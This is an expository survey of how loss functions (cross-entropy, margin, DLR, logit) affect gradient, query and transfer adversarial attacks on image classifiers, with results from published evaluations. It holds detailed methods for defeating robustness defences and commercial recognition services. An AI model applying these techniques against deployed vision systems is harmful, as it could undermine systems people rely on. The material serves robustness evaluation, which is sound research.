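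The other complete failure was a network trained with a defence that assigns each image to the nearest of several fixed class centres. Its logits are negative distances to those centres. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was usually close to 0 and the others close to −200, as in the last row of the table apart from a constant shift. When they divided the logits by a large constant, accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They then replaced cross-entropy with the squared distance to a wrong class's centre and minimised it for each wrong class in turn, which brought accuracy below 0.5%.

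They leave open whether PGD with the margin loss could also reduce this defence's accuracy to near zero. Croce and Hein's tables suggest it can. On a network trained with the same defence, accuracy under APGD was 85.6% with cross-entropy and less than 0.2% with the margin loss.

Rounding can also cause problems when the logits are ordinary. Another defence that Tramèr and colleagues attacked combines many two-way classifiers. Its code mapped each output to the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied softmax and, for the attack, took another logarithm. They suspected that this chain made the gradients unstable. The original evaluation had already strongly suggested a problem, because the network appeared to keep nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that limit lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier of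 ten equally common classes can do better than about 10%.

They removed the unstable operations and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. Accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031 fell below 20%, compared with the 57% that the defence's inventors had reported. Targeting each wrong class separately, restarting five times and counting any success during the attack brought accuracy under 5%. The first drop reflects both the code repair and the change of loss, so it doesn't measure the effect of either one alone.

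### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The margin loss avoids the rounding in softmax, but its value still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein warn that a network with extreme enough scaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR loss, which the attacker maximises:

DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

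Here z_(1) is the largest logit and z_(3) the third largest. Adding a constant to all logits changes neither difference. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant multiplies both differences by it, so the constant cancels in the ratio. For the cat photograph with logits of 4, 3 and 0, the loss is −(4 − 3)/(4 − 0) = −0.25. Tripling the logits to 12, 9 and 0 gives −3/12, which is also −0.25.

The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second would make the loss useless for correctly classified images. Their numerator is the gap between the two largest logits, so the loss would always be −1. With the third-largest logit, the loss stays between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive only when the image is misclassified. If the correct class falls below third place, the loss exceeds 1 and can grow without limit as the three largest logits draw together.

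Dividing the margin by a fixed positive number would not change PGD's sign steps on a single image, so the DLR loss can differ from the margin loss in this setting only because the attack also changes the denominator. For the cat photograph, the gradient of the DLR loss with respect to the logits is −0.19 for cat, +0.25 for dog and −0.06 for fox. The attack therefore lowers the fox logit slightly, whereas the margin loss would give it no gradient. The difference grows when the model is confident. With logits of 10, 1 and 0, the gradient is −0.01, +0.10 and −0.09, so the attack mainly pushes the two wrong logits apart and barely lowers the correct one.

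This can help or hurt. The table shows the accuracy of some of the CIFAR-10 networks under APGD, rounded to whole percentages. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The perturbation limit is about 8 in every case.

| How the network was trained | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed class centres | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues' method | 79 | 40 | 45 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 69 | 64 | 49 |
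| Bilateral adversarial training | 68 | 64 | 37 |
| Feature scattering | 62 | 52 | 49 |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 60 | 61 | 62 |
| Ordinary adversarial training with PGD | 45 | 46 | 46 |

Attacks with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 48.5% on average over the 43 networks, about one point lower than with the margin loss and 5.5 points lower than with cross-entropy. Its advantage comes from networks on which the other losses do badly. On the last two networks in the table, cross-entropy was slightly stronger. With a Euclidean budget, Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the three losses.

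Against the network with bilateral adversarial training, the margin loss helps little and the DLR loss helps a great deal. The dependence of APGD's step size on the value of the loss can't be the main reason, because ordinary PGD with a fixed step of twice the budget showed the same gap, with 57% accuracy under the margin loss and 35% under DLR. The extra push on the denominator must therefore have mattered. The step size mattered about as much, since PGD with the DLR loss left 55% accuracy when the step was a tenth of the budget. Croce and Hein suspect that defences like this one make the loss too irregular for gradients to be reliable, and that very large steps work better because they resemble a guided random search.

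Cross-entropy does best against randomised defences, which add randomness to the classifier so that its answer to the same image can vary. In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on such defences, accuracy under APGD was 0.6 to 5.4 points lower with cross-entropy than with DLR. Their explanation is that a single error is not enough. Cross-entropy continues to lower the correct class's probability after the label has changed, which makes the error more likely to persist despite the randomness, and a low cap would remove this advantage.

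The explanation is plausible but does not fit the largest gaps. Six of the nine tests used three versions of one network, and Croce and Hein note that randomness has little influence on that network. Cross-entropy led by 3.4 to 5.4 points in those six tests and by only 0.6 to 2.8 in the other three. Something else about that network probably favours cross-entropy.

### One search for each wrong class

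Even when the gradient is accurate, an attack can head for a wrong class that it cannot reach within the budget. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain the problem with a classifier that has one input and three classes. Their example works with simple numbers. Suppose the attacker can change the input by an amount d between −1 and 1, and the two wrong logits exceed the correct one by

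- −0.5 + 0.4d for the first wrong class, which reaches at most −0.1
- −0.5 − 0.8d for the second, which reaches +0.3 at d = −1

Only the second class can produce an error. The margin loss uses only the wrong class that is currently ahead, so an attack that starts anywhere above zero moves to d = 1 and gets stuck there with the prediction still correct. One random start fails half the time, and two both fail a quarter of the time. Cross-entropy averages over the wrong classes and gives more weight to the one whose logit changes faster. In this example it fails only from starting points above about 0.58, or 21% of the time. An attack that runs one search for each wrong class cannot fail, because each gap is a straight line with a single highest point.

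Gowal and colleagues call this attack MultiTargeted. It maximises z_t − z_y for one wrong class t at a time, as does BETA, which Robey and colleagues published four years later. Gowal and colleagues prove that if the model is linear within the budget, one search per wrong class always finds the best perturbation.

They also ran the ordinary attack, PGD with two random starts, in a million trials on random linear classifiers with three classes. It found an error in 96.2% of the cases where one existed. It never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but it succeeded in only 92.4% of cases when just one was. The problem should therefore be worse on robust networks, which leave fewer wrong classes within reach.

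On trained networks the gains were small. The table gives accuracy under attack, with the same number of gradient steps for both methods.

| Network and limit (pixel scale 0 to 1) | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | Best result per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained, 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with TRADES, 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |
| MNIST, PGD-trained, 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |

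The last column combines these two attacks with a third that uses both kinds of loss. MultiTargeted improved on PGD by 0.5 and 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, but was 0.2 points worse on MNIST. PGD had an advantage, because Gowal and colleagues tuned its optimiser, step size and loss for each network and left MultiTargeted's settings fixed. Both attacks were also allowed a very large number of gradient steps on CIFAR-10, 180,000 per image.

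Gowal and colleagues attribute the reversal to how nearly linear the networks are around each image. The CIFAR-10 networks are almost linear there, so one search per class is usually enough. The MNIST network is not, and an attack on it benefits more from many starting points than from trying different classes. To check this, they trained a smaller, more linear MNIST network, and MultiTargeted did better on it.

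Croce and Hein found a similar pattern when they replaced the DLR loss with a version that targets one wrong class at a time. The targeted version was stronger on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but weaker on six of nine for MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by about 1 to 3 points more than the untargeted version on most networks, and by up to 12.5 points more on a few. Some of the gain may come from its nine searches per image, compared with five for the untargeted version.

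Small differences between attacks can change how defences rank. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks, one with extra layers meant to remove noise and one without. The network with the extra layers appeared more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under the MultiTargeted attack, so some of the apparent benefit came from errors that PGD missed.

The choice of target matters more when the untargeted loss doesn't match what counts as an error. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence with one detector per class, which predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is low. Its inventors attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. That loss doesn't include the correct class's score, so an attack can improve it by raising all scores equally, without changing the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues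 instead took each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the highest of the others. Once the chosen class led by a small amount, the attack raised only its score. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, this reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. The new attack ran a separate 100-step search for every wrong class, so some of the 18-point drop may come from the extra searching.

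### Changing the loss during the attack

Running a full search for each loss or class multiplies the computation. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, instead switch between losses within a single run of 100 steps. Alternating gave a stronger attack than any single loss on all 25 adversarially trained networks they tested (15 for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet). Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the individual gains are small.

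Their analysis suggests that switching losses makes the search visit points further apart. A perturbation that is a local maximum for one loss need not be one for another, so switching can free a search that is stuck. In the one-dimensional example, a margin attack that started at d = 0.3 would move towards d = 1. If the attacker switched to cross-entropy before d passed 0.58, the attack would reverse direction and find the error.

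Antoniou and colleagues also describe an earlier attack by Ma and colleagues that changes its loss halfway through to address imbalanced gradients. Suppose the two parts of the margin loss, lowering the correct logit and raising the strongest rival, contribute +0.9 and −0.1 to the gradient at one pixel. The sign of the sum is positive, so the second part has no effect. If the same happens at most pixels, the attack effectively only lowers the correct logit, even if raising the rival would cause an error more easily. Ma and colleagues' attack therefore optimises one part alone for the first half of the steps and both parts for the second half. On the next restart, it begins with the other part.

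A third approach, by Sriramanan and colleagues, adds a term to the margin loss that favors perturbations that move the model's output away from its output on the clean image. The term's weight falls to zero during the run, so the final steps use only the margin loss. On CIFAR-10, with 100 steps and no restarts, Antoniou and colleagues' alternating attack had a higher success rate than both of these attacks on most networks.

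### Why evaluations use several losses

No single loss is reliable enough to test an unknown defence. AutoAttack therefore combines four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the targeted DLR loss, an attack that minimises the size of the perturbation, and one that needs no gradients. It counts an image as fooled if any of the four succeeds. On Croce and Hein's 49 deterministic networks, accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 percentage points higher than under the best of the four attacks. With the targeted DLR loss, the largest gap was under 12 points.

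Combining attacks also helps when none of them fails outright, because different attacks fool different images. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the best single attack left 44.28% accuracy and the combination left 44.04%. On the network with bilateral adversarial training, the figures were 29.10% and 26.93%; its inventors had reported 66.9%. On 13 of the 49 networks, AutoAttack lowered accuracy to more than 10 points below what the original papers had claimed.

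Across the 2025 experiments by Le and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, neither cross-entropy nor DLR did better every time, which is still a reason to run both.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed set of attacks can replace one designed for the particular defence. Results on a defence called k-winners-take-all support them. This defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an image make the network's output jump, and an attacker can't rely on its gradients. On a CIFAR-10 network that uses it, accuracy was 40% under APGD with cross-entropy, 32% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss, and 18.5% under all of AutoAttack.

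Tramèr and colleagues kept plain cross-entropy when they attacked the same defence on another network. At each step they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps, the accuracy of the adversarially trained version of the network had fallen to 0.16%.

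## Does the loss matter when the attacker cannot use the target model's gradients?

When an attacker can't compute the target model's gradients, the choice of loss can matter more than it usually does with PGD. This is true of both main options, query attacks and transfer attacks. In a query attack, the attacker sends altered copies of an image to the model and uses the scores it returns, usually one probability or logit per class. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a source model and then tries it on the target. The attacks below compute a new perturbation for each image.

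### Only the order of the losses counts in a random search

Many query attacks use random search. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe one of the most effective. With an l-infinity limit of ε, it works as follows:

1. The attacker adds vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, with random values of +ε or −ε in each colour channel.
2. The attacker picks a random square and sets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, again separately for each colour channel.
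3. The attacker queries the model and computes the loss from its scores.
4. If the loss is better than the best so far, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise discards it.

The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the query budget runs out.

The attack uses the loss only to compare two images. Replacing the loss L with φ(L), where φ is a strictly increasing function, doesn't change which image has the higher loss. Two runs with the same random squares, one using L and the other φ(L), therefore keep the same changes and end with the same image after the same number of queries. For example, raising −ln p is the same attack as raising 1 − p, unless the computer rounds p to exactly 1.

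A cap makes all losses above it equal, so the search stops making progress once the loss reaches the cap. With K classes, a cap of at least ln K does no harm, because the attack has already succeeded by then. With a cap of 1.61 and 1,000 classes, the search could get stuck on an image that the model still classifies correctly. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks without gradient access, uses the loss max(0, margin), where the margin is the correct class's lead. This loss also has a plateau, but it does not hinder the attack because it begins exactly where the attack succeeds.

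Some query attacks instead estimate the gradient from small differences in the loss. The size of those differences matters, but φ scales them all by nearly the same positive factor. If the attacker then uses only the sign of the estimated gradient for each step, φ again has almost no effect.

Cross-entropy and the margin loss can rank images differently when there are three or more classes. The cat photograph has logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for fox. If a random change raises fox to 2.5, the cross-entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.46, so an attacker using cross-entropy keeps the change. An attacker using the margin loss discards it because the gap between cat and dog is still 1. If the next candidate has logits of 4, 3.1 and 0, the margin-loss attacker keeps it because the gap has narrowed to 0.9, but the cross-entropy attacker discards it because the loss would fall from 0.46 to 0.35.

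Cross-entropy can lead the attacker to discard an image that fools the model, because a correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. This can't happen with the margin loss, and an attacker using cross-entropy can avoid it by checking the label of every candidate, which needs no extra queries.

### Cross-entropy and margin in Square Attack

Square Attack uses the margin loss by default for untargeted attacks. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, measured the effect of replacing it with cross-entropy. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a limit of 8 and up to 15,000 queries per image. The medians include only successful attacks.

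| Loss | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 85.0% | 335 |
| Cross-entropy, target fixed during the run | 98.0% | 756 |
| Cross-entropy, target known in advance | 99.0% | 640 |
| Margin, untargeted | 98.7% | 366 |
| Margin, target fixed during the run | 98.7% | 396 |

Tariolle and Yger drew a small sample of 100 validation images for their experiments but don't say how many they used for this comparison. A rate of 98.7% can't come from one run on each of 100 images. It would fit 74 successes out of 75, and their significance test for the margin loss used 74 images, so the margin rows may be based on fewer images than the others. Even so, the difference between 15 failures in 100 and one in 75 is unlikely to be due to chance.

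Tariolle and Yger attribute the failures to what they call class drift. Cross-entropy increases whenever the correct class loses probability, no matter which classes gain it. The attack may therefore raise the probability of fox, then dog, then another class, and use up its queries before any of these classes overtakes the correct one. The margin loss improves only when the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival narrows.

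The remedy keeps cross-entropy but fixes a target class after a short untargeted phase. From then on, the attack raises the probability of the wrong class that was most probable at the switch. This almost closed the gap to the margin loss. The median query count is higher, but this is misleading because the switch added successes on difficult images that take many queries. Adding a fixed target to the margin loss did not improve it, as expected from the explanation.

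The target has to be a class that the attack can reach. With a budget of 10,000 queries, a randomly chosen target lowered the success rate from 81% to 53%. Targeting the class ranked second on the clean image from the start gave 96%, and waiting five queries before choosing the target gave 99%.

These gains also depend on the network. With 10,000 queries, untargeted cross-entropy fooled the other four ordinary networks on all 100 images, so a better loss could not raise the success rate. On two adversarially trained networks, tested with 50 images, fixing a target made no significant difference. On the larger of the two, the attack on most images either succeeded within 100 queries or failed after using the whole budget, which left few images where a better-directed search could help.

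Tariolle and Yger argue that their method is still useful because the margin loss needs logits, which an attacker may not see. This argument is weaker than it seems, because an attacker who receives all the probabilities can compute the margin from their logarithms, as Hayes and Danezis did.

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues instead used cross-entropy to the target class, because they found that the margin loss needed too many queries. They give no figures for the comparison. They suggest that the strongest rival class keeps changing during the search, so changes to the image made against different rivals cancel out. They noticed this particularly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Cross-entropy takes all the rivals into account at once. A targeted attack also doesn't need the margin loss to give it a direction, as an untargeted attack does, because it already has a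 target class.

### Defences that disturb the order

If a random search depends on comparing losses, a defender can disrupt it by making those comparisons unreliable. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a new random number at every query. The predicted label stays the same, but the margin the attacker sees changes at random. Suppose an image has a true margin of 1 and the defence multiplies it by 0.5, so the attacker records 0.5. If the defence then multiplies a better candidate's margin of 0.8 by 5, the attacker sees 4 and discards that candidate.

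On 1,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 12.75, this defence lowered Square Attack's success rate against ResNet-50 from 100% to 59.55% when the factor ranged from 0.5 to 10, and to 48.52% when it ranged from 0.5 to 1,000. With the wider range, successful attacks needed 14 queries on average, compared with 74 without the defence. Most of these attacks probably succeeded before a small random factor produced a recorded loss that later candidates could not beat.

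Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who averages ten queries for each candidate. On a CIFAR-10 network with the narrower range, averaging raised the success rate from 40% to 55%. Switching to the DLR loss might work better. This loss does not depend on the scale of the logits, so its value would be the same whatever factor the defence applied.

An older defence, AAA, changes the scores so that the attacker's loss follows a wave instead of falling steadily towards success. This is not an increasing transformation, so it reverses some comparisons. Dashtbani and colleagues countered it by reversing the search direction whenever ten attempts in a row brought no progress. This raised the success rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 45.8% to 81.4%, but successful attacks needed about 2,900 queries on average instead of 115.

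### Why targeted cross-entropy fades in a transfer attack

A transfer attack has full access to the source model's gradients, but its goal is to fool a different target model. The two models have different decision boundaries, so a perturbation that only just fools the source may fail on the target. Pushing an image further after it fools the source is therefore useful in a transfer attack, even though it can waste the budget of a universal perturbation.

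Targeted cross-entropy is poorly suited to an attacker who cannot use the target model's gradients, because its gradient weight, 1 − p_t for a target class t, shrinks as the attack succeeds. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability and the logit of t exceeds that class's logit by g, the weight is 1/(1 + e^g), which is about 0.007 when g is 5 and 0.00005 when g is 10. The plain logit loss keeps a weight of 1 however large g becomes.

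*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) tested how much this matters on 1,000 ImageNet-like images, each with an assigned target class. The attacks used a perturbation limit of 16 and a step size of 2. They all included momentum, gradient smoothing and random image resizing at each step, which help prevent the perturbation from fitting the source model too closely. The comparison also included Po+Trip, an earlier loss designed to increase the gradient as the attack succeeds and to move the image away from its original class.

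The table gives the share of images that the target model assigned to the attacker's class after 20, 100 and 300 iterations.

| Source → target | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6% | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7% | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4% | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4% | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1% | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9% | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4% |
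| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4% | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7% | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.6% | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.5% | 3.3 / 8.7 / 11.2% |
| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6 / 2.1 / 2.4% | 0.6 / 2.0 / 2.5% | 0.8 / 1.6 / 2.9% |

When attacks crafted on ResNet-50 were transferred to DenseNet-121, the logit loss was only 2.4 points ahead of cross-entropy after 20 iterations, but 30 points ahead after 300. Zhao and colleagues think earlier studies missed the difference because they typically stopped at 20 iterations or fewer.

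The size of the gap depends on whether the source models resemble the target. When the attacker computed the perturbation on several source models at once and some of them resembled the target, the average success rate after 100 iterations was 87.7% with cross-entropy and 88.1% with the logit loss. When none of the sources had a similar architecture, the logit loss again had a much higher success rate. Zhao and colleagues also sent 100 images to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial recognition service. The attacker's class appeared among the returned labels for 18 images with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy. The correct class disappeared from the labels for 51 images with each loss, so the logit loss helped only with getting the service to return the attacker's class.

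The logit loss also helps a perturbation made on one image work on others. Zhao and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on a plain grey image and added them to all 1,000 photographs. When VGG-16 was both the source and the target model, the perturbations moved 65.9% of the photographs into the target class with the logit loss and 20.1% with cross-entropy, averaged over 1,000 target classes.

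### The direction matters as well as the fading

Zhao and colleagues attribute the results to the shrinking gradient, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their attacks take sign steps. Their momentum term also divides each gradient by its total size before adding it to the earlier ones. A gradient of 0.00005 therefore moves the image as far as a gradient of 1. They attribute Po+Trip's weak results to larger gradients making its steps too long, but this should not happen for the same reason.

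Rounding probably isn't the main cause, though it could still make a small gradient disappear. The target's part of the gradient rounds to zero at a lead of about 17, but *Logit Margin Matters* found that the target's average lead over the other leading classes levelled off at around 10 with cross-entropy.

The remaining difference is the direction of the gradient. Cross-entropy raises the target class's logit and lowers those of the other classes, mainly the ones with the highest logits on the source model. The logit loss only raises the target class's logit. The highest-scoring other classes may well differ from one network to another, in which case lowering their logits on the source model does little on the target model.

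Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T before the softmax, gives good evidence for this. If one rival class's logit is 3 above another's, the higher one gets 95% of the gradient weight shared between the two at T = 1, but only 65% at T = 5. With sign steps, any benefit from T must come mostly from the resulting change in the gradient's direction.

*Logit Margin Matters* repeated Zhao's experiment with scaled cross-entropy and two other losses, margin calibration and the angle loss, averaging five runs. Margin calibration divides the logits by the current gap between the two largest, which caps the target's probability at 73% and keeps the gradient from fading. The angle loss increases the cosine between the image's last-layer features and the target class's weights. The figures are success rates after 300 iterations.

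| Loss | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG-16 → ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7% | 18.4% | 0.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 47.5% | 6.9% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 49.3% | 9.7% |
| Margin calibration | 76.5% | 47.2% | 12.0% |
| Angle | 77.2% | 47.8% | 0.5% |
| Logit | 71.8% | 43.5% | 11.6% |

Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 5 raised the success rate of cross-entropy attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 by 35 points, putting it 6 points above that of the logit loss. At T = 100, the rate was 72.3%, almost the same as with the logit loss, since the two losses have nearly the same gradient direction at such a high temperature. No single T was best for every source model.

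The angle loss is bounded, since a cosine can't exceed 1, yet it beat the unbounded logit loss on two of these three pairs. It almost completely failed on the third. A loss therefore doesn't need to be unbounded to transfer well. An unbounded loss can even reduce the benefit of adding another term. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a term that rewards similar features in the whole image and in parts of it. This term helped only slightly with the logit loss, which the paper attributes to the logit loss growing without limit while the similarity term is bounded.

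### How well the results hold up

The retest in *Logit Margin Matters* closely matches Zhao's main results, but not one of the exceptions. For the easiest target, the class ranked second on the clean image, Zhao and colleagues found that cross-entropy beat the logit loss (89.9% to 83.8%). In the retest, the logit loss scored almost the same, at 83.7%, but cross-entropy reached only 77.4%. For the lowest-ranked class, the logit loss results were again close (52.8% and 52.4%), while cross-entropy fell from 25.1% to 7.0%. Cross-entropy's advantage on easy targets is therefore uncertain, although with T = 5 it reached 91.3% on the second-ranked class, behind only the angle loss (92.4%).

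The newer losses do not always beat the logit loss. Margin calibration had a success rate of only 23.0% on the lowest-ranked class, less than half the logit loss's rate. On Google Cloud Vision, the logit loss succeeded on 16 of 100 images, scaled cross-entropy on 15 and margin calibration on 12, so the gains on research networks did not carry over to that service.

Scaling also helped attackers who train a generator network to produce a perturbation for each image, mainly against networks other than the source. With ResNet-50 as the source, T = 5 raised the targeted success rate from 97.2% to 99.2% on ResNet-50 and from an average of 76.0% to 90.2% on four other networks.

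Later tests on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, show smaller differences. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), perturbations computed on DenseNet-121 had an average success rate of 10.3% with either the logit loss or margin calibration. Fine-tuning the perturbations with the paper's method raised the rates to 13.8% and 15.6%, respectively. Even the better loss failed on most images when the target was a very different kind of network from DenseNet-121.
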